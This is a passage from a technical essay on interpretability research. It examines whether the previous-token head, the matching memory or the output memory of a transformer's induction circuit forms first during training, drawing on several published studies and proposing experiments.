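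Previous-token attention describes a trained first-layer head well. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety group Redwood Research described a test on two-layer attention-only models. Replacing a previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. For an induction head, a simple exact-match rule recovered only about 65%. Prefix matching on random tokens therefore probably describes the second-layer head less fully than previous-token attention describes the first-layer head.

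The bigger problem with the apparent bottom-up order is that the prefix-matching score also depends on the first layer. Suppose the matching memory is finished and adds 5 to a position's attention score when that position holds a full copy of the current token. In a test with 96 visible positions, the correct position gets 2% of the second layer's attention if the previous-token head puts 10% of its attention on the previous token, 11% if it puts 50% there, and 49% if it puts 90% there. The second-layer score would seem to lag behind the first-layer score even though the second layer had finished learning.

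Numerically integrating the three-parameter model of Muşat and colleagues with 16 pairs gives an idea of how long such a lag can be. First-layer attention to the correct item reaches 0.1 at about time 560, and second-layer attention to the correct label does so at about time 620. The previous-token head seems to lead by almost 10% of the training time so far, although its underlying parameter is still behind the matching memory's when first-layer attention reaches 0.1. In the language model, the stage between the two rises lasted 2,000 of the first 8,500 steps, or 24%. That lead is longer, but the comparison is loose because one lead is measured between attention thresholds and the other between stage boundaries.

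### Earlier signs of a connection between the layers

Hoogland and colleagues also measured how strongly the second-layer heads' keys read from what the first-layer heads write. For a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$, this K-composition score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Two unrelated random heads in this model's 256-dimensional residual stream would score about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06. A higher score means that the second head's keys are sensitive to the directions in which the first head writes.

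The heads that later formed the circuit began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500, before the main rise in previous-token attention. This counts against a bottom-up order in which the second layer starts composing only after the previous-token head has formed. But the composition score doesn't show that the matching memory was learned first, because it can rise when either head's weights change. It also doesn't measure whether the second head matches equal tokens, as the trace of $M_h$ does.

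The optimizer also complicates comparisons with the theory. Hoogland and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. A small but steady gradient can therefore move a weight about as fast as a large one. In the three-parameter model, this would remove much of the previous-token head's disadvantage once the matching memory had begun to grow. Real training is less clear-cut, because variation between batches can obscure a weak gradient. Gibson and colleagues caution that more sophisticated optimizers add effects their theory doesn't capture.

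Results can also differ between heads with the same role. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), a follow-up on the same kind of model, uses a version of the learning coefficient that measures one head at a time on one type of data. On computer code, the curve for one induction head turned and peaked several thousand steps later than the curve for the other. This gap is at least as long as the 2,000-step stage between the start of previous-token attention and the start of prefix matching. The second layer's apparent lag therefore depends on which induction head we time.

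Hoogland and colleagues trained five models with different seeds, and the learning coefficient showed the same first four stages in all of them, but they report detailed head scores for only one run. The repeated stages make it more likely that the order is typical, though they don't show that previous-token attention rose first in every run.

### Two order parameters on Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues track two order parameters, which are numbers that distinguish one phase of training from another. The first, $\phi_\delta^{(1)}$, measures how much the first layer attends to the previous state. The second, $\phi_\beta^{(2)}$, measures how selectively the second layer attends to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The researchers also estimate how many positions each layer effectively attends to.

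How these numbers change during training depends on how many different Markov chains the training data contains. With more than about 94 chains, the model stays on the unigram plateau and then switches abruptly to the bigram solution. After the switch, both order parameters are high, and the first layer has gone from attending broadly to focusing on the previous state. Gibson and colleagues don't say which parameter rises first. The two appear to rise together, but $\phi_\beta^{(2)}$ is another attention score that depends on the first layer.

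In their reduced model, the match started about six times as fast as the previous-token head when the loss counted only the last prediction. Ordinary language-model training counts the prediction at every position, and averaging the same formulas over all positions reduces the initial ratio to about three. Early positions help the previous-token head more because the direct correlation it uses is relatively stronger in a short context.

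With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer memorizes them. It first identifies the current chain from how often each state occurs, and later from pairs of neighbouring states. In that later phase, $\phi_\delta^{(1)}$ is high while $\phi_\beta^{(2)}$ remains low. The first layer has learned to attend to the previous state, but the second layer averages information about pairs over the whole sequence instead of matching states. A previous-token head can therefore form without a working induction head.

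Near the threshold, the outcome depends on the seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on 94 chains. Some formed an induction head fairly early, while others still had none after 50,000 iterations. The team also found that slowing only the gradient on previous-state attention roughly doubled the number of chains needed for an induction head. How fast the first layer learns therefore affects whether induction forms before memorization takes over, but this doesn't show whether the previous-token head or the matching memory forms first.

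With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the model first learns induction and then, given enough training, replaces it with memorization. The match disappears but attention to the previous state remains, the reverse of what happened in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*.

### Why natural text might train the first layer directly

A previous-token head may form early because it helps predict natural text even without an induction circuit. If a tokenizer splits "Python" into "P", "y", "th" and "on", the pair "P", "y" is much stronger evidence that "th" comes next than "y" alone. A first-layer head can attend to "P" from the position of "y" and raise the score of "th" without the second layer.

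The gradient for this route follows from the softmax. Suppose the first-layer head gives position *s* an attention weight $A_{ts}$ when the current position is *t*, and its value and output matrices multiply to $\Phi$. Leaving out layer normalization and everything the second layer does with the result, the downhill slope for the attention score on position *s* is

$$A_{ts}\sum_k\bigl(\mathbb{1}\{y=k\}-\hat p(k)\bigr)\,w_U(k)^\top\Phi\,(x_s-\bar x_t),$$

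where $x_s$ is the vector at position *s* and $\bar x_t$ is the attention-weighted average of the visible vectors. The slope is positive if copying more from position *s* would correct the current prediction error. It contains neither the matching memory nor the second layer's output memory, so the head can learn while both are still zero.

It does contain $\Phi$, so the first layer has its own multiplication rule, under which the head needs a useful output before it can learn where to attend. Uniform attention can provide this output at first, because the average over the context includes the recent tokens that help predict the next one. This agrees with the analysis by Im and colleagues, in which value matrices grow before key-query matrices in every layer.

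A one-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues trained for comparison is the best evidence that natural text provides such a gradient. At the same checkpoint, about step 900, the one-layer and two-layer models both began to use position information and to improve on common three- and four-token strings. The one-layer model has no second-layer match, and because it is attention-only, it can combine the current token with earlier ones only through attention. Its gradient towards useful recent tokens must therefore have come directly from the prediction.

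This doesn't prove that the one-layer model formed a sharp previous-token head, because a head that spreads its attention over several recent tokens could also learn common strings. In the two-layer model, some heads attended slightly more to the previous token during the same improvement. Hoogland and colleagues say only that learning these strings may involve previous-token heads.

Gibson and colleagues' memorizing transformer is stronger evidence for the general mechanism, because its previous-state attention grew while its induction measure stayed low. But unlike Hoogland and colleagues' attention-only model, it has feed-forward layers, which turn each pair of states into a new representation.

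### How much of the order this explains

In Hoogland and colleagues' model, predictions of common strings began to improve at step 900, but the main rise in previous-token attention didn't start until about step 6,500. The simplest version of the explanation, in which predicting those strings is the whole cause, doesn't account for this delay of about 5,600 steps. K-composition was growing in the meantime, so a stronger gradient through the developing match may have caused the later rise.

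The test may also account for part of the delay, because random sequences contain few common strings. A head that had learned to attend to the previous token only in familiar combinations would score low at first, and its score would rise once it attended that way for all tokens. Both the small early rise and the larger later one could then come from direct prediction. Previous-token scores on ordinary text, which Olsson and colleagues used, would help distinguish between these explanations.

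The tokenizer may also make direct prediction unusually important in this model. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so it splits many words that a larger vocabulary keeps whole. Hoogland and colleagues built their list of common strings from entries in GPT-2's vocabulary that the small tokenizer splits. Many of these strings are therefore pieces of a single word, and the previous piece is often a strong clue to the next. The previous token may be less useful on its own with the 65,536-token vocabulary that Olsson and colleagues used.

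The handling of position information might also make the first layer's job easier. Both language-model studies fed position vectors directly into attention instead of adding them to the residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues note that a head can then easily attend to a fixed relative position. A head in a model that adds positions to the token embeddings must first separate the two kinds of information. If the previous-token head forms early in the models from these studies, this design may be part of the reason.

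Direct prediction probably isn't the only source of the gradient, since extra weight on repeated patterns made previous-token heads develop faster in *Patterning*. Direct prediction may start the first layer's learning and the induction circuit may then strengthen it, but none of these studies measured how much of the gradient comes from each.

A direct test would be to train the same language model while blocking the gradient from the second layer's keys to the first layer. If previous-token heads still formed at the usual time, direct prediction would be enough to explain them. If they never grew beyond the small early rise, the match would account for most of their growth in normal training. Unlike freezing the second layer, this would leave both layers free to learn.

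### The missing curve for the output memory

The published curves for previous-token attention and prefix matching don't show when the output memory formed. A second-layer head could learn early to copy whatever it attends to, yet still attend to the wrong places. Improved in-context learning doesn't show when the output memory formed either, because it requires the whole circuit. Even if the previous-token heads in Hoogland and colleagues' model formed before prefix matching, the output memory could have formed first, followed by the previous-token head and then the matching memory, which isn't a bottom-up order.

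Olsson and colleagues found copying heads in one-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads. Names and subject words tend to recur in a text, so copying, which raises the scores of tokens already seen, helps even without a precise match. In natural text, the output memory may therefore receive gradient independently of the rest of the circuit, as the previous-token head may. The matching memory has no equally obvious use outside the circuit, so it could be learned last.

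Their measurements of in-context learning are consistent with some copying before the abrupt change, when the loss was up to 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms.) After the change, the difference was about 0.4 nats. Copying under broad attention could explain some of the early difference, but so could clues about a text's subject or language.

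The copying scores from the same study could give a more direct answer if they were corrected. Olsson and colleagues accidentally left out the start-of-sequence token in the copying test, which gave some heads misleadingly low scores. Repeating the test with that token on Hoogland and colleagues' closely spaced checkpoints, and measuring the unweighted trace of $M_h$ and the previous-token score on the same checkpoints, would show when each of the three parts appears in a single run.
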